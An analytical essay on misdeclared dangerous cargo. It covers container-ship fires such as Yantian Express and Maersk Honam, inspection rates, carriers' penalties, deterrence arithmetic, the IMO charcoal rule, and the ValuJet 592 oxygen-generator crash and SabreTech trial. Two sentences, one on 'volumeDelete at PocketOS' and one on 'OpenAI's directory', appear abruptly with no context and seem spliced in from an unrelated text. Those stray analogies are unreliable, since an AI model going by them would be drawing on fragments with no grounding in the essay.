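Avoiding delay is another motive. Before charcoal can travel as ordinary cargo, an accredited laboratory usually has to test whether it heats up by itself, and the manufacturer has to certify that it has cooled for long enough after production. A shipper who declares the charcoal as something else avoids the testing fee and the wait.

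Some shippers don't know that their goods are dangerous. The World Shipping Council's *Misdeclared dangerous goods remain a persistent threat to shipping and supply chains* (2026) gives the example of a shipment booked as "hand tools" that turned out to be tools with lithium-ion batteries. An exporter could easily think of a cordless drill as a hand tool and never consider whether to declare it as dangerous.

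Such mistakes become easier as the chain of firms gets longer. A factory may sell to a trader, who hires a forwarder, who passes the load to another forwarder to combine with other customers' goods. Each can copy the description from the previous document. The person who books the shipment may never have seen the cargo, and may sincerely believe a description that the factory invented. Fining the firm that signed the declaration then punishes the wrong firm, unless the fine leads forwarders to question their customers.

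Nobody has good figures on how many false declarations are deliberate. Joe Kramek, who heads the World Shipping Council, blames "a small group of irresponsible actors" and says the vast majority of shippers do the right thing. His organisation represents the shipping lines, which would rather blame a few bad customers than a booking system that relies on what customers declare.

### Charcoal under another name: Yantian Express

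Around midnight on 3 January 2019, fire broke out among the containers on the deck of Yantian Express, a German ship crossing the North Atlantic to Halifax. *Fire in the area of the deck cargo* (2020), by Germany's marine accident investigators (BSU), describes how the crew of 22 fought the fire in gale-force winds until they had almost run out of air cylinders for their breathing apparatus. All of them left the ship on 6 January. Five volunteered to return three days later, and salvage crews put out the last burning container on 26 January. The report lists damage to the ship and cargo but no deaths.

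The investigators were particularly interested in a container that had come to the port of Vũng Tàu from Ho Chi Minh City. The shipping documents listed 22 tonnes of "coconut pellets", a fuel made from ground coconut shells, but the container held small cubes of coconut charcoal, probably for water pipes. Charcoal can react slowly with oxygen in the air and give off heat. In a tightly packed block, the heat in the middle can't escape, and the charcoal may ignite after some weeks. The BSU cites two earlier charcoal fires, one after 44 days in a container and the other after 35 days at sea.

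The container had been shipped without any of the documents required for charcoal. The BSU couldn't rule out that someone had chosen the false name to avoid the tests. It emailed the forwarder and the consignee (the firm due to receive the goods) for more information, but neither replied, so it couldn't establish who made the charcoal or how long it had been packed.

The crew had first seen flames in two other containers, one of baby clothes and one of plastic shopping bags. But the charcoal stood next to the bags, and it burns with so little smoke that the crew could easily have missed it. The investigators judged the charcoal the likely source by eliminating other explanations. They had no direct proof, and the contents of most nearby containers had burned away.

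Even an honest shipper might not have put a danger label on this charcoal. A government laboratory inferred from a small sample that a 10-centimetre cube wouldn't ignite at 140 °C, which would have passed the standard test. From the same sample, it calculated that about 27 cubic metres, close to the volume of a small container, could ignite by itself below 50 °C. Passing the test therefore wouldn't have shown that a full container was safe. Declaring the cargo as charcoal would still have helped, because the shipping line's planners could have considered the risk of carrying 22 tonnes of it.

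Much of the cost of such a fire falls on people who labelled their own goods correctly. Cyprus Shipping News reported that the shipping company declared general average on 25 January, invoking an old maritime rule under which the shipowner and everyone with cargo aboard share the cost of saving the voyage. *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (Schuler, 2026) reports that contributions can reach 50% of a cargo's value. An importer whose shoes arrive undamaged may still have to pay a large part of their value because another shipper's charcoal caught fire.

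### Undeclared oxidisers: KMTC Hongkong

On 25 May 2019, a fire and explosion on the South Korean ship KMTC Hongkong at Laem Chabang, Thailand, sent more than 130 people to hospital. FreightWaves' *Toxic chemicals likely caused KMTC Hong Kong fire* reports that inspectors found 325 tonnes of calcium hypochlorite, a disinfectant, in 13 containers and chlorinated paraffin wax in another five. Officials thought the chemicals were the most plausible cause. The ship's carrier hadn't told the port about the 13 containers of calcium hypochlorite.

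Accounts differed on whether and where the cargo had been declared. The port authority said that the shipper hadn't disclosed it, according to The Nation's *Toxic chemicals caused seaport fire* (2019). In Bangkok Post's *Port fire sparks scrutiny*, a representative of the carrier said that the containers hadn't been declared at the port where they were loaded. But Thailand's deputy transport minister told reporters that they had been declared at the origin and destination, "but not during the route", according to The Nation's *Investigators find 325 tonnes of hazardous chemicals onboard cargo ship* (2019).

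The dockworkers and firefighters at Laem Chabang had no reason to expect 325 tonnes of oxidiser. If the shipper hid the cargo, this is another case of a false label at the source. If the minister was right, the shipper may have been honest and someone further along failed to pass the information on. The statements don't settle who was at fault, because they came from officials and a company that could all expect blame. A heavier penalty on shippers might prevent false labels but would do little about failures to pass information on.

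### A correct declaration in a doubtful class: Maersk Honam

Maersk Honam was crossing the Arabian Sea on 6 March 2018 when a smoke alarm sounded from one of its forward holds. The crew noticed white smoke and a smell like chlorine. They released carbon dioxide into the hold, but the fire spread to the containers on deck and smoke filled the living quarters. The crew abandoned ship about two and a half hours after the alarm. Another vessel picked up 23 of the 27 crew, one of whom died on the way to medical treatment. The other four were missing, and searchers later found the remains of three.

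The hold contained 54 containers of sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, another pool disinfectant, stacked together in a block of more than 1,000 tonnes. TSIB couldn't establish the cause conclusively because the fire had destroyed most of the evidence, but it thought the disinfectant had probably begun to decompose, giving off heat and chlorine-smelling gas. An expert found no sign of misdeclared cargo in the hold, and Maersk found none when it opened other randomly selected containers from the same shippers.

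The shippers had declared the disinfectant as class 9, as the code allowed. A special provision exempts it from class 5.1 unless it meets the criteria for another class, and the expert traced this exemption to a decision in 1980. The industry put it in class 9 because it poisons sea life. It does, but the class 9 label drew attention to this smaller danger and was of little use to firefighters.

Quantity mattered, as it did with the charcoal. Laboratories had tested the disinfectant in small packages, but the expert pointed out that a single container could hold 20 tonnes, about 400 times as much as a typical drum. In that quantity, the reaction might start to run away at temperatures a ship's hold can reach.

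The ship carried more useful information about the disinfectant than its hazard class. TSIB reviewed seven manufacturers' safety data sheets for the disinfectant, and most described it as an oxidiser and recommended flooding it with water rather than using carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire by cutting off its oxygen, but an oxidiser can supply oxygen itself. However, the crew didn't know what was burning, and the hold had no system for flooding it with water.

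A stricter class might not have saved the ship. The rules allowed class 5.1 goods in that hold, and 11 containers of them were already there. The crew could have flooded the hold only by cutting holes in the hatch covers while standing in toxic smoke. TSIB still recommended reviewing the class and carrying such goods on deck, where a crew can reach them with water. Inspections and fines aimed at dishonest shippers would not have helped, because the shippers had followed the rules.

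Sometimes the rules allow dangerous cargo to travel without a label. CHIRP's *Container fire*, a case from a confidential reporting scheme for seafarers, describes a load of charcoal that caught fire. The shipper hadn't needed to declare it as dangerous because a special exemption applied. The crew lost time trying to find the other charcoal containers on board, but they got the fire under control and nobody was hurt. The IMO has since tightened the rules on charcoal. *World Shipping Council Calls for IMO Action on Lithium Battery Cargo Safety* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the council wants governments to close a similar gap for containers packed with thousands of lithium batteries.

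### A missing warning: MSC Flaminia

Investigators of the Yantian Express and Maersk Honam expressly avoided assigning liability, but the courts did assign it for the MSC Flaminia. That ship exploded in the mid-Atlantic on 14 July 2012, on its way from Charleston to Antwerp. Three crew members died and the fire destroyed hundreds of containers, according to Judiciary UK's *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Co S.A. v Stolt Tank Containers BV & ors* (2023).

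The MSC Flaminia carried tanks of divinylbenzene, a liquid whose molecules can link into chains. This reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up further. In the Southern District of New York's *In re M/V MSC Flaminia* (2017), everyone agreed that a runaway reaction of this kind had caused the explosion, but they disagreed about who was responsible for letting it develop. The manufacturer, Deltech, and the shipper, Stolt Tank Containers, blamed conditions at the dock in New Orleans and aboard the ship.

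The trial court partly accepted Deltech and Stolt's account of the physics. Justia's *In re: M/V MSC Flaminia* (2023) says the court found that the main causes included the decision to ship from New Orleans rather than a port in the north-east, the early filling of the tanks, the conditions in which they waited at the terminal, and their position on the ship. But the court put the whole fault on Deltech (55%) and Stolt (45%) because they hadn't adequately warned the others how dangerous the liquid was. It cleared the ship's owner, its operator and MSC, the line that carried the cargo.

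The dispute was about handling, which a class can't fully describe. The liquid would have had the same class in January as in July, or from a cooler port. As with volumeDelete at PocketOS, an accurate name wasn't enough, because the terminal and crew needed advice on how long the tanks could safely stand in the heat and what to keep them away from.

On appeal in June 2023, the judges upheld the finding that Deltech and Stolt had negligently failed to warn, but reversed a separate finding of strict liability, which would have made them pay even if they had taken every reasonable care. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of shipping judgments, strict liability didn't apply because MSC had carried the chemical many times and its management knew in general that it was sensitive to heat, so MSC couldn't claim to have been unaware of the danger. A carrier that knows something about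 a hazardous cargo can therefore lose the claim that is easiest to prove. In principle this gives carriers a reason to ask fewer questions about their cargo, though the risk of losing a ship is surely a much stronger reason to ask them.

Stolt's parent company set aside $155 million after the appeal, according to The Maritime Executive's *Stolt-Nielsen Sets Aside 155m After Losing MSC Flaminia Appeal*. That is a serious penalty, but it came 11 years after the explosion, and only because the victims could identify two companies with enough money to be worth suing. The forwarder that ignored the BSU's emails about the charcoal would be harder to sue. The American ruling didn't free MSC of every cost. MSC was also liable under a separate award, and in November 2022 an English judge ruled that it couldn't limit what it owed, a decision MSC appealed.

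### What inspectors find

Governments can open containers in their ports to check them against the rules. The IMO published the combined results each year until recently, and the World Shipping Council took over when it stopped. *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026) reports the results for the latest year.

| Year | Inspected units with a deficiency |
|---|---|
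| 2025 | 10.36% |
| 2024 | 11.39% |
| 2023 | 11.00% |
| 2022 | 7.84% |
| 2021 | 10.86% |
| 2020 | 7.41% |
| 2019 | 6.54% |
| 2018 | 8.40% |
| 2017 | 8.64% |

The 2025 figure is based on 93,079 inspected units, of which 9,645 had deficiencies. A deficiency can be a false declaration, but it can also be a missing sign, an error in the documents or a badly secured load. A drum of paint with the right class and a loose strap counts as much as a container of charcoal under a false name. The published totals don't separate misdeclaration from other faults, so the true rate of misdeclaration among inspected units could be much lower than 10%. Inspectors could also have missed some misdeclared cargo, since an official who checks only the signs and paperwork would have passed the "coconut pellets".

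The inspected units may also differ from the rest, because inspectors who choose containers that look suspicious will find more faults than they would in a random sample. Only seven of the IMO's more than 170 member states reported results for 2025: Chile, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Ports also differ in what they look for. Members of BIFA, the British freight forwarders' association, told it that some UK ports concentrate on particular faults (BIFA, 2025). The Maritime Executive's *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* (2025) multiplied the 2024 rate by an estimated 250 million containers a year to get 27.5 million with possible safety problems, but the data can't support that estimate.

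The trend is uncertain for the same reasons. The rate was above 10% in four of the five years from 2021, which may mean that shippers have become more careless or that inspectors have become better at choosing which containers to open. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate fell by about one percentage point while the number of inspections rose by a fifth. If the extra inspections covered more ordinary cargo, the rate could have fallen without any shipper behaving differently.

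The National Cargo Bureau, an American inspection body, found far more faults when it examined 500 containers. *Extent of mis-declared cargo revealed* (2020), published by Allianz, a large insurer of ships and cargo, reports that 55% failed, about eight times the governments' rate of 6.54% for 2019. Among containers with dangerous goods, 69% of imports and 38% of exports failed. The bureau also failed containers for poorly secured cargo, so the results exaggerate misdeclaration if read as showing its "true extent", as an Allianz risk consultant described them. The gap between the bureau's rate and the governments' mostly shows how much a failure rate depends on which containers inspectors open and what they count as a fault.

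Allianz's 2026 review of shipping safety puts the worldwide rate of container-ship fires at one every 17 days, or about 21 a year. Misdeclared cargo accounts for roughly a quarter of cargo-related incidents, which include more than fires. Others in the industry put its share of fires much higher. A spokesman quoted by FreightWaves in 2020 said the root cause in nearly all cases was cargo that people had declared imprecisely and then handled wrongly, "whether on purpose or not".

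Neither estimate can be very precise, because a serious fire destroys the evidence of what was in the containers. On Yantian Express, the BSU identified the charcoal only because some of the cubes hadn't burned. It couldn't rule out that the surrounding containers had false labels too.

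## How carriers and states respond to false cargo declarations

Shipping lines and governments can't open every container, so they try to make false declarations less profitable or easier to spot. Lines charge shippers who misdeclare dangerous goods, and some governments fine them. Most large lines now use software to flag suspicious bookings. The IMO has also abolished the exemption that let some charcoal travel as ordinary cargo. In the deterrence condition, s < pF, a charge or fine raises F and better screening raises p. The charcoal rule also raises p, because an inspector who opens a container can now usually recognise undeclared charcoal on sight.

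### What a false declaration costs the shipper

After several ship fires in 2019, the German line Hapag-Lloyd set a charge for misdeclared dangerous goods of $15,000 per container, plus the cost of putting things right (The Maritime Executive's *Hapag-Lloyd Imposes Steep Fines for Misdeclared Dangerous Goods*). HMM of South Korea set the same $15,000 charge for cargo from China (Splash247's *Liners rally to impose fines on misdeclared cargoes*). Evergreen of Taiwan set fines ranging from $4,000 (The Loadstar's *Carriers to fine rogue shippers for misdeclared goods in containers*) to $35,000 per container (Splash247's *Evergreen levies $35,000 per container fine for misdeclared hazardous cargo*).

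Carriers' charges for false declarations now vary even more. Maersk (2025) charges $5,000 per bill of lading, the document that covers one shipment, or $15,000 per container in China. ZIM's *Cargo Misdeclaration Policy Update* (2026) sets the charge at $15,000 per container, and Ocean Network Express' *Notice of Surcharge Update* sets it at $30,000. TS Lines' *Regarding Misdeclaration and False Reporting of Cargo* (2025) requires customers to pay $100,000 per container within three days. Carriers generally bill separately for any damage or extra handling.

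Whether these charges deter anyone depends on what a false declaration saves. In Ocean Network Express' *Notice of Surcharge Updates* (2026), which covers imports from Asia through Savannah in the United States, the surcharge for most class 9 goods is $300 per 40-foot container. Explosives, radioactive materials and containers with large built-in lithium batteries cost an extra $2,500. By the deterrence condition, lying stops paying when

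p > s / F

| Line | Charge for one container | Detection rate needed if the lie saves $300 | Detection rate needed if the lie saves $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, outside China | $5,000 | 6% | 50% |
| ZIM, and Maersk in China | $15,000 | 2% | 17% |
| Ocean Network Express | $30,000 | 1% | 8% |
| TS Lines | $100,000 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The table applies one line's surcharges to every line's penalty, so its rates are only rough. The surcharge may also be a small part of the saving. *Research on maritime unpacking inspection mechanism of ship-borne dangerous goods containers* (Wang, 2021) put freight for dangerous goods at 50% to 100% above the ordinary rate. At a hypothetical ordinary rate of $2,000, a false declaration would save $1,000 to $2,000. A line that charges a $15,000 penalty would have to catch about 7% to 13% of false declarations for the expected penalty to match that saving.

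Lying is harder to deter in the earlier example of a banned cargo, where the lie saves a sale worth $15,000 in profit. Even if the shipper loses the sale when the line discovers the false label before loading, a $15,000 charge deters the lie only if the line catches more than half of such lies.

### How often anyone looks

The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many false declarations go unnoticed. Seven governments reported inspecting 93,079 units in 2025, or about one in 2,700 of the industry's estimated 250 million containers a year. If random inspection at that rate were a shipper's only risk, the penalty would have to exceed about $800,000 to deter a false declaration that saves $300.

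The true risk is surely higher than 0.04% for many shippers, because other governments inspect containers without reporting the results, officials tend to choose suspicious containers, and lines carry out their own checks. But an inspector who opens a container may not recognise what is in it.

Wang, who worked for the maritime authority in Fujian, a province in south-east China, reports that the authority dealt with 22 to 38 cases of false or concealed declarations a year between 2016 and 2020. There were 24 cases in 2020, when Fujian's ports handled the equivalent of 17.26 million 20-foot containers. If even one in 10,000 of those had held undeclared dangerous goods (an invented rate), the authority would have caught about 1.4% of them. That would be too few for a $15,000 penalty to deter someone who saves $300 or more.

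Inspections in Fujian were expensive for the authority, which had to pay to open a suspect container, store it and test a sample. A qualified laboratory might be in another city, and couriers often refused to carry samples of dangerous goods. Wang adds that a port with strict inspections risks losing shippers to a nearby port. A local government that wants the trade therefore has a reason to keep inspections lax, and much of the risk falls on the ship that carries the cargo.

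### Why raising the penalty has limits

Unlike most victims of a false label, a shipping line holds the goods, and Ocean Network Express reserves the right to keep them until the customer pays. But according to Wang, owners in Fujian could abandon cargo worth less than the fine, leaving a dangerous container on a dock not licensed to store it. A $100,000 charge exceeds the value of many cargoes, so a shipper with few other assets may never pay it in full.

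The carrier also has to decide whom to charge. Martyn Benson, a shipping veteran who commented on Splash247's report in 2019, wanted fines ten times higher but expected endless disputes over whether the trader, shipper, buyer or forwarder had made the false declaration. Maersk holds both the shipper and the consignee responsible. This makes payment more likely, but the consignee may not have known what the shipper declared.

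Analysts quoted in Daily FT's *Fires at sea hit decade high as industry flags misdeclared cargo risks* (2026) said that officials often focus on the ship after a fire because it is within their jurisdiction, while the false declaration may have been made in another country.

Some penalties discourage honest corrections. Ocean Network Express charges $30,000 if it discovers a misdeclaration and $15,000 if the customer asks to correct it. Suppose an exporter learns after booking that its cleaning powder is an oxidiser. Telling the carrier costs $15,000. If the carrier would otherwise have a 2% chance of finding out, saying nothing costs an average of $600. Correcting the mistake is cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%, so an exporter who thinks only about the charge will keep quiet, and the powder may travel in the wrong part of the ship. Free corrections would remove this incentive,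 but a dishonest shipper could then lie on every booking and correct only the ones the carrier questioned.

Higher penalties may also encourage better concealment, as Norm Loiseau, a dangerous goods consultant, warned in another comment on the 2019 charges. If a shipper can cut the risk of detection from 2% to 1% by stacking harmless boxes behind the container doors, doing so is worth up to $150 when the penalty is $15,000 and up to $1,000 when it is $100,000. The larger penalty still deters some shippers, but those who continue to lie have more reason to spend money on hiding their cargo.

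There seems to be no study that measures what fines have done to false cargo declarations. The nearest work is theoretical. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a 2026 paper on people who can either earn a good rating or fake it, gives an example in which the honest route costs 0.6 and faking a report of one's assets costs 0.2. Detection costs the faker a further 2. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), the total expected cost of faking is therefore

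0.2 + 2p

This comes to 0.3 with a 5% chance of detection, so the person fakes, and to 1.0 with a 40% chance, so the person takes the honest route. A 4% chance of a loss ten times as large would have the same effect on behaviour, although the paper shows that different mixes of detection and penalty aren't equally good for society. If the honest route costs more than the good rating is worth, stronger deterrence makes the person give up on the rating rather than earn it honestly. An exporter whose cargo every shipping line refuses is in that position, because the only honest choice is not to ship.

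*Dose blockchain-based agri-food supply chain guarantee the initial information authenticity?* simulated food supply chains and found that higher penalties made companies more willing to share true information up to a point, but that penalties that were too severe could discourage them. The simulation didn't use shipping data. Zis studied a real shipping rule, the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, and found that some fines were no larger than the violator's gain. With fines that small, violators wouldn't lose money by breaking the rule even if inspectors caught all of them.

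Lines could also reduce s by lowering their surcharges. When TT Club, a transport insurer, welcomed the 2019 charges, its risk director Peregrine Storrs-Fox encouraged lines to minimise unnecessary restrictions and surcharges on dangerous goods. Halving a $300 surcharge lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence as much as doubling the fine would, without making concealment more worthwhile. But handling dangerous cargo safely costs money. Ocean Network Express attributes its new Savannah surcharges to higher terminal costs, and if the line absorbed those costs, shippers of harmless goods would probably pay part of them.

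### Choosing containers from booking data

Niels Gunner Schermer, who ran Maersk's dangerous goods operations in 2019, called fines a "reactive measure" and wanted better screening. In September 2025 the World Shipping Council launched a shared system, the Cargo Safety Program. Schuler (2025) reported in *WSC Launches Global Cargo Safety Program to Combat Rising Containership Fires* that lines with over 70% of the world's container capacity had joined at launch. By spring 2026 their share was above 75% by tonnage.

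Suppose an exporter books battery-powered tools as "hand tools", as in the earlier case. Software from the National Cargo Bureau checks the wording, compares the booking with normal patterns of trade and looks for other signs of risk. If it flags the booking, the line's staff review it and, if necessary, have the container opened. Inspection results go back into the system to improve later screening. Kramek (2026) explains in *Turning the tide on cargo fires* that the check takes place at booking, so the line can question a shipper before the container reaches the ship. This also helps with honest mistakes, which a fine can't deter.

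Keywords work best against shippers who keep using the same false name. Inspectors in Fujian repeatedly found corrosive substances such as sodium hydroxide and formic acid declared as "ceramic frits", a material for glazes. Wang therefore suggested that they watch for "ceramic", "frits" and similar words. A shipper who learns this can choose a different name. A pattern of trade is harder to disguise, and Wang also proposed comparing what local chemical companies produce with what they declare for transport. But some inconsistencies are innocent, because customs and maritime authorities use different lists of goods and can record the same shipment under different names.

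Even accurate software would produce many false alarms at this scale. An earlier version of the tool, Hazcheck Detect, processed more than 10 million bookings a month, according to Maritime Professional's *WSC Selects NCB for Liner Shipping Cargo Safety Program*. To use invented rates, if one booking in 1,000 hid dangerous goods, and the software flagged 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 8,000 dangerous bookings and about 100,000 harmless ones each month. The lines couldn't open all of these shipments, so the final detection rate would depend heavily on how well their staff chose which ones to open.

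In June 2026 the World Shipping Council said the programme had already prevented "thousands of incidents". These were probably bookings that lines corrected or refused rather than fires, since there are only about 21 container-ship fires a year worldwide. Most of that cargo would have arrived safely anyway. The council doesn't appear to have published the number of bookings flagged, containers opened or dangerous goods missed, so its claim is weak evidence of how much the programme has raised p.

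In Xiamen, one of Fujian's ports, the maritime authority began using a similar system to screen every electronic cargo list. Its success rate in investigating false declarations then rose from less than 50% to 73%, according to Wang. If the authority investigated as many containers as before, it would have caught roughly 50% more offenders. The success rate doesn't cover the containers it didn't investigate. Shen, Chen and colleagues developed another method of choosing bookings to inspect because inspection offices were opening many containers to find few offenders (*A data-driven inspection method for identifying container bookings with concealed hazardous materials*, 2024).

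Lines also need to learn about each other's dishonest customers, or a shipper caught by one line can book with another. The plan in the World Shipping Council's *Cargo Safety Program* included a database of verified shippers, but public accounts so far describe lines sharing patterns more than names. According to Kuehne+Nagel's *WSC launches Cargo Safety Program to battle misdeclaration*, lines submit their inspection data, and others can act on what it reveals about, for instance, a particular trade on a particular route. BIFA describes the shared data as anonymised, so a line might learn to be suspicious of charcoal from a certain port without learning who had lied about it.

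That may be changing. An amendment to the council's agreement with its members, in effect since April 2026, allows them to keep databases of incidents involving undeclared goods. The Federal Maritime Commission, the American regulator that publishes such agreements, lists the purpose as better cargo screening. ZIM also tells customers that it may pass misdeclaration data to the authorities. If three-quarters of the industry refused a shipper after one deliberate lie, the lost business could hurt the shipper far more than a $15,000 charge. But a mistaken entry could ruin an honest exporter. Shippers who lie might also get around a refusal by changing their company name or using a line outside the programme.

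### Charcoal without the exemption

Until recently, special provisions 925 and 223 of the code let shippers send charcoal as ordinary cargo, usually after a small cube of it had passed the self-heating test.

This exemption was easy to abuse because an inspector who opened the container couldn't tell by looking whether the charcoal had passed the test, and the certificate might belong to a different batch. Even a genuine certificate didn't guarantee that the cargo was safe, because charcoal that passes the test as a small cube can still ignite in a full container, as probably happened aboard Yantian Express.

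After a series of fires, the IMO removed the exemption. The amendment deleted provision 925 and stopped shippers from using provision 223 for ordinary charcoal, according to The Compliance Center. The replacements are provisions 978 and 979, according to West P&I, a ship insurer. Shippers now have to declare all charcoal in containers as dangerous goods and follow new rules on treatment, packing and stowage (MarineLink's *Charcoal to be Treated as Dangerous Cargo* (2025)). The change doesn't apply to charcoal carried loose in a ship's hold, which has its own code. It was voluntary from 1 January 2025 and became mandatory a year later, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2024). The shipping line MSC brought the mandatory date forward to 1 November 2025 for cargo on its ships (*IMDG 42-24* (2025)).

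An inspector now only has to establish that the cargo is charcoal. OpenAI's directory similarly requires developers to mark any file-deleting tool as destructive, even if the files go to a recycle bin. In both cases, the supplier can no longer argue that its product is an exception.

The rule doesn't stop a shipper from calling charcoal something else. The container on Yantian Express travelled as "coconut pellets" without a charcoal certificate, so abolishing certificates wouldn't have exposed it. The rule may even lead more exporters to lie, because those whose charcoal used to pass the test can now save money by giving it a false name. For the rule to work, inspectors and booking software have to catch false names.

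Honest exporters pay for the rule even when their charcoal would never have caught fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new requirements add $1,000 per container and that a serious fire costs $50 million. The rule would be worth its cost if it prevented one fire for every 50,000 containers. But exporters would pay the $1,000, while much of the benefit would go to crews, shipowners and people with other cargo on board. Some exporters might also lose access to a port. According to Wang, several Chinese ports refused or restricted containers of dangerous goods after the 2015 explosion at Tianjin. A small charcoal producer that depends on such a port may have to stop exporting or declare its cargo falsely.

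It is too early to tell how many fires the rule has prevented. It has been mandatory worldwide for only 11 months, the latest inspection results are for 2025, and there seem to be no published figures for charcoal fires since the change.

Special provision 188, the lithium battery exemption that shipping lines want to close, raises the same problem of quantity. Arora points out in *Op-Ed* that ships are carrying more and more lithium-ion batteries. But a stricter rule that covered every phone, laptop and cordless drill would affect far more honest shippers. It would also put danger labels on many more containers, and a crew fighting a fire would still need to know which held enough batteries to matter.

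## Dangerous goods in the air: ValuJet Flight 592 and American enforcement

Air cargo also depends on what shippers declare, but an aircraft's crew has minutes rather than days to deal with a fire. Shipping lines mostly respond to a false declaration by charging the customer a fee. An American airline that finds undeclared dangerous goods must report them to the government, which can then fine the shipper.

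On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami for Atlanta and crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people aboard. The forward hold contained five cardboard boxes of oxygen generators. The shipping ticket described the generators as empty, but nearly all of them were probably full.

### How full canisters became "empty"

A chemical oxygen generator is a steel cylinder that supplies oxygen to the masks above an airliner's seats. Pulling the mask's cord removes a pin, which lets a spring-loaded hammer strike a small explosive charge. The charge makes a core of sodium chlorate react, which gives off oxygen and heats the shell to as much as 260 °C. A safety cap over the charge stops the generator from firing by accident.

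*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the boxes reached the aircraft. ValuJet had bought three used airliners and sent them to SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami. Most of the generators on two of the airliners had passed their 12-year service life, so ValuJet ordered SabreTech to replace all the generators on those two. Mechanics removed about 144, of which only about 6 had fired. The rest still worked.

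ValuJet's work card required the mechanics to put a safety cap on every unused generator. SabreTech had no caps, because its Miami staff had never done this job and its contract seems to have made ValuJet responsible for supplying them. One mechanic said he had raised the problem with a supervisor, who replied that the company had no caps. The supervisor denied that anyone had mentioned it. The mechanics taped down the cords or cut them off and put most of the generators in boxes.

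Mechanics then signed the cards to certify that the work was complete. One of them knew about the caps but hadn't checked whether anyone had fitted them. He told investigators he had been thinking about whether the aircraft was fit to fly with its new generators. An inspector who knew the old generators needed caps also signed, after a colleague assured him that the stores department would take care of it. The mechanics were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late.

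One of ValuJet's representatives at SabreTech said he had seen generators without caps, warned mechanics that they were hazardous and asked for their box to be moved. Someone moved it about three weeks later, and he didn't find out where. He said he had also spoken to a SabreTech inspector, supervisor and project manager, but all three denied it.

The mechanic who had asked about caps carried three of the boxes to the shipping area. He did not tell anyone there what was in them, and SabreTech had no written rule requiring him to. A few days later, the director of logistics told staff to clear the floor because a potential customer was coming to inspect the building.

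A stock clerk repacked the generators in bubble wrap, sealed the boxes and labelled them "aircraft parts". He didn't know what the generators were. The mechanics had attached green tags, which meant "repairable" in SabreTech's system, and had written "out of date" or "expired" on them. The clerk took the tags to mean the generators were empty, and didn't read the writing. He asked a colleague to put "Oxygen Canisters - Empty" on the shipping ticket. The colleague, who never saw inside the boxes, shortened "Oxygen" to "Oxy" and put "Empty" in quotation marks.

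ValuJet didn't carry dangerous goods and had trained its ramp staff to reject boxes with hazard labels, but these boxes had none. The lead ramp agent said he showed the ticket to the first officer and that they didn't discuss the word "empty". The NTSB concluded that accepting the boxes wasn't unreasonable, given what the ramp staff and crew had been told.

The mechanics knew that the generators could fire, but they didn't write the ticket, and the clerk who chose the word "empty" didn't know what he was packing. By the time the boxes reached the airline, the ticket and the packaging agreed, so checking one against the other would have found nothing wrong.

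The NTSB thought that even the correct red tag, used for condemned parts, would probably have made no difference, because the clerk also sent red-tagged parts back to customers. A plain danger warning on each cylinder might have helped. The manufacturer had printed one on new generators since 1988, but most of the old ones dated from 1979 and 1980.

Two physical precautions would have been more reliable than either label. Safety caps would very likely have prevented the fire even with the wrong paperwork. Discharging the old generators before disposal would have made the word "empty" true. Alaska Airlines told its mechanics to do this, and the manufacturer's manual included the same instruction, but ValuJet's work card left it out.

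### Whom the investigators blamed

The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet had failed to oversee its contractor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of hold. The hold was designed so that a fire would run out of oxygen, which doesn't work when the cargo itself produces oxygen.

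Before the crash, the FAA knew of five fires that oxygen generators had started between 1986 and 1994. The NTSB had recommended detectors and extinguishers in 1988, but the FAA rejected the idea in 1993 because it didn't think the benefits justified the cost. The NTSB concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed if it had had this equipment.

The FAA also overlooked a source of undeclared dangerous goods by inspecting airlines but not repair shops, although its own investigations had traced the earlier fires to generators removed during maintenance. Its dangerous goods inspections fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995, partly because of the demands of security work. The FAA inspector responsible for SabreTech visited often, but he also oversaw 30 other certificate holders.

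### What prosecutors had to prove

In 1999 a grand jury indicted SabreTech and three employees, the first time the government had prosecuted an aircraft repair station over a crash. The appeal judgment, *United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc* (Dubina, 2001), describes the charges and their outcomes.

| Charge against SabreTech | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False statements on maintenance records | Knowing and wilful | Acquitted |
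| Breaking the packaging, marking and labelling rules | Wilful | Acquitted |
| Placing destructive devices on an aircraft | Wilful | Acquitted |
| Causing the generators to travel by air (eight counts) | Wilful or reckless | Guilty of recklessness, reversed on appeal |
| Failing to train staff in the dangerous goods rules | Wilful | Guilty, upheld on appeal |

Broadly, people act wilfully if they know that what they are doing is unlawful, and recklessly if they consciously ignore a risk. They are merely careless if they should have noticed a danger but didn't. The stock clerk was at most careless, because he believed the label. The mechanics who signed the work cards were closer to lying, since at least one knew that the generators needed caps. But prosecutors had to show that people knew the record was false when they signed it, and a tired mechanic could answer that he had been thinking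 about the aircraft rather than the discarded parts. The jury acquitted the company of making false statements, and neither of the two employees who stood trial was convicted.

The trial judge fined SabreTech $2 million and ordered it to pay $9.06 million in restitution. The appeal court threw out the eight recklessness convictions because a reckless violation was a crime only if the rule had been issued under the aviation statute. The government had issued its dangerous goods rules under a different statute, which at the time punished only wilful violations. The court therefore never decided whether SabreTech had been reckless. It also threw out the restitution order, because the law allowed restitution only for those eight counts.

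Dubina wrote that SabreTech's staff "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes", yet the court upheld the company's conviction for failing to train them. That failure was much easier to prove than what a particular clerk had believed. SabreTech had a dangerous-goods manual, so the jury could infer that it knew the rules, and several employees testified that they had received no training.

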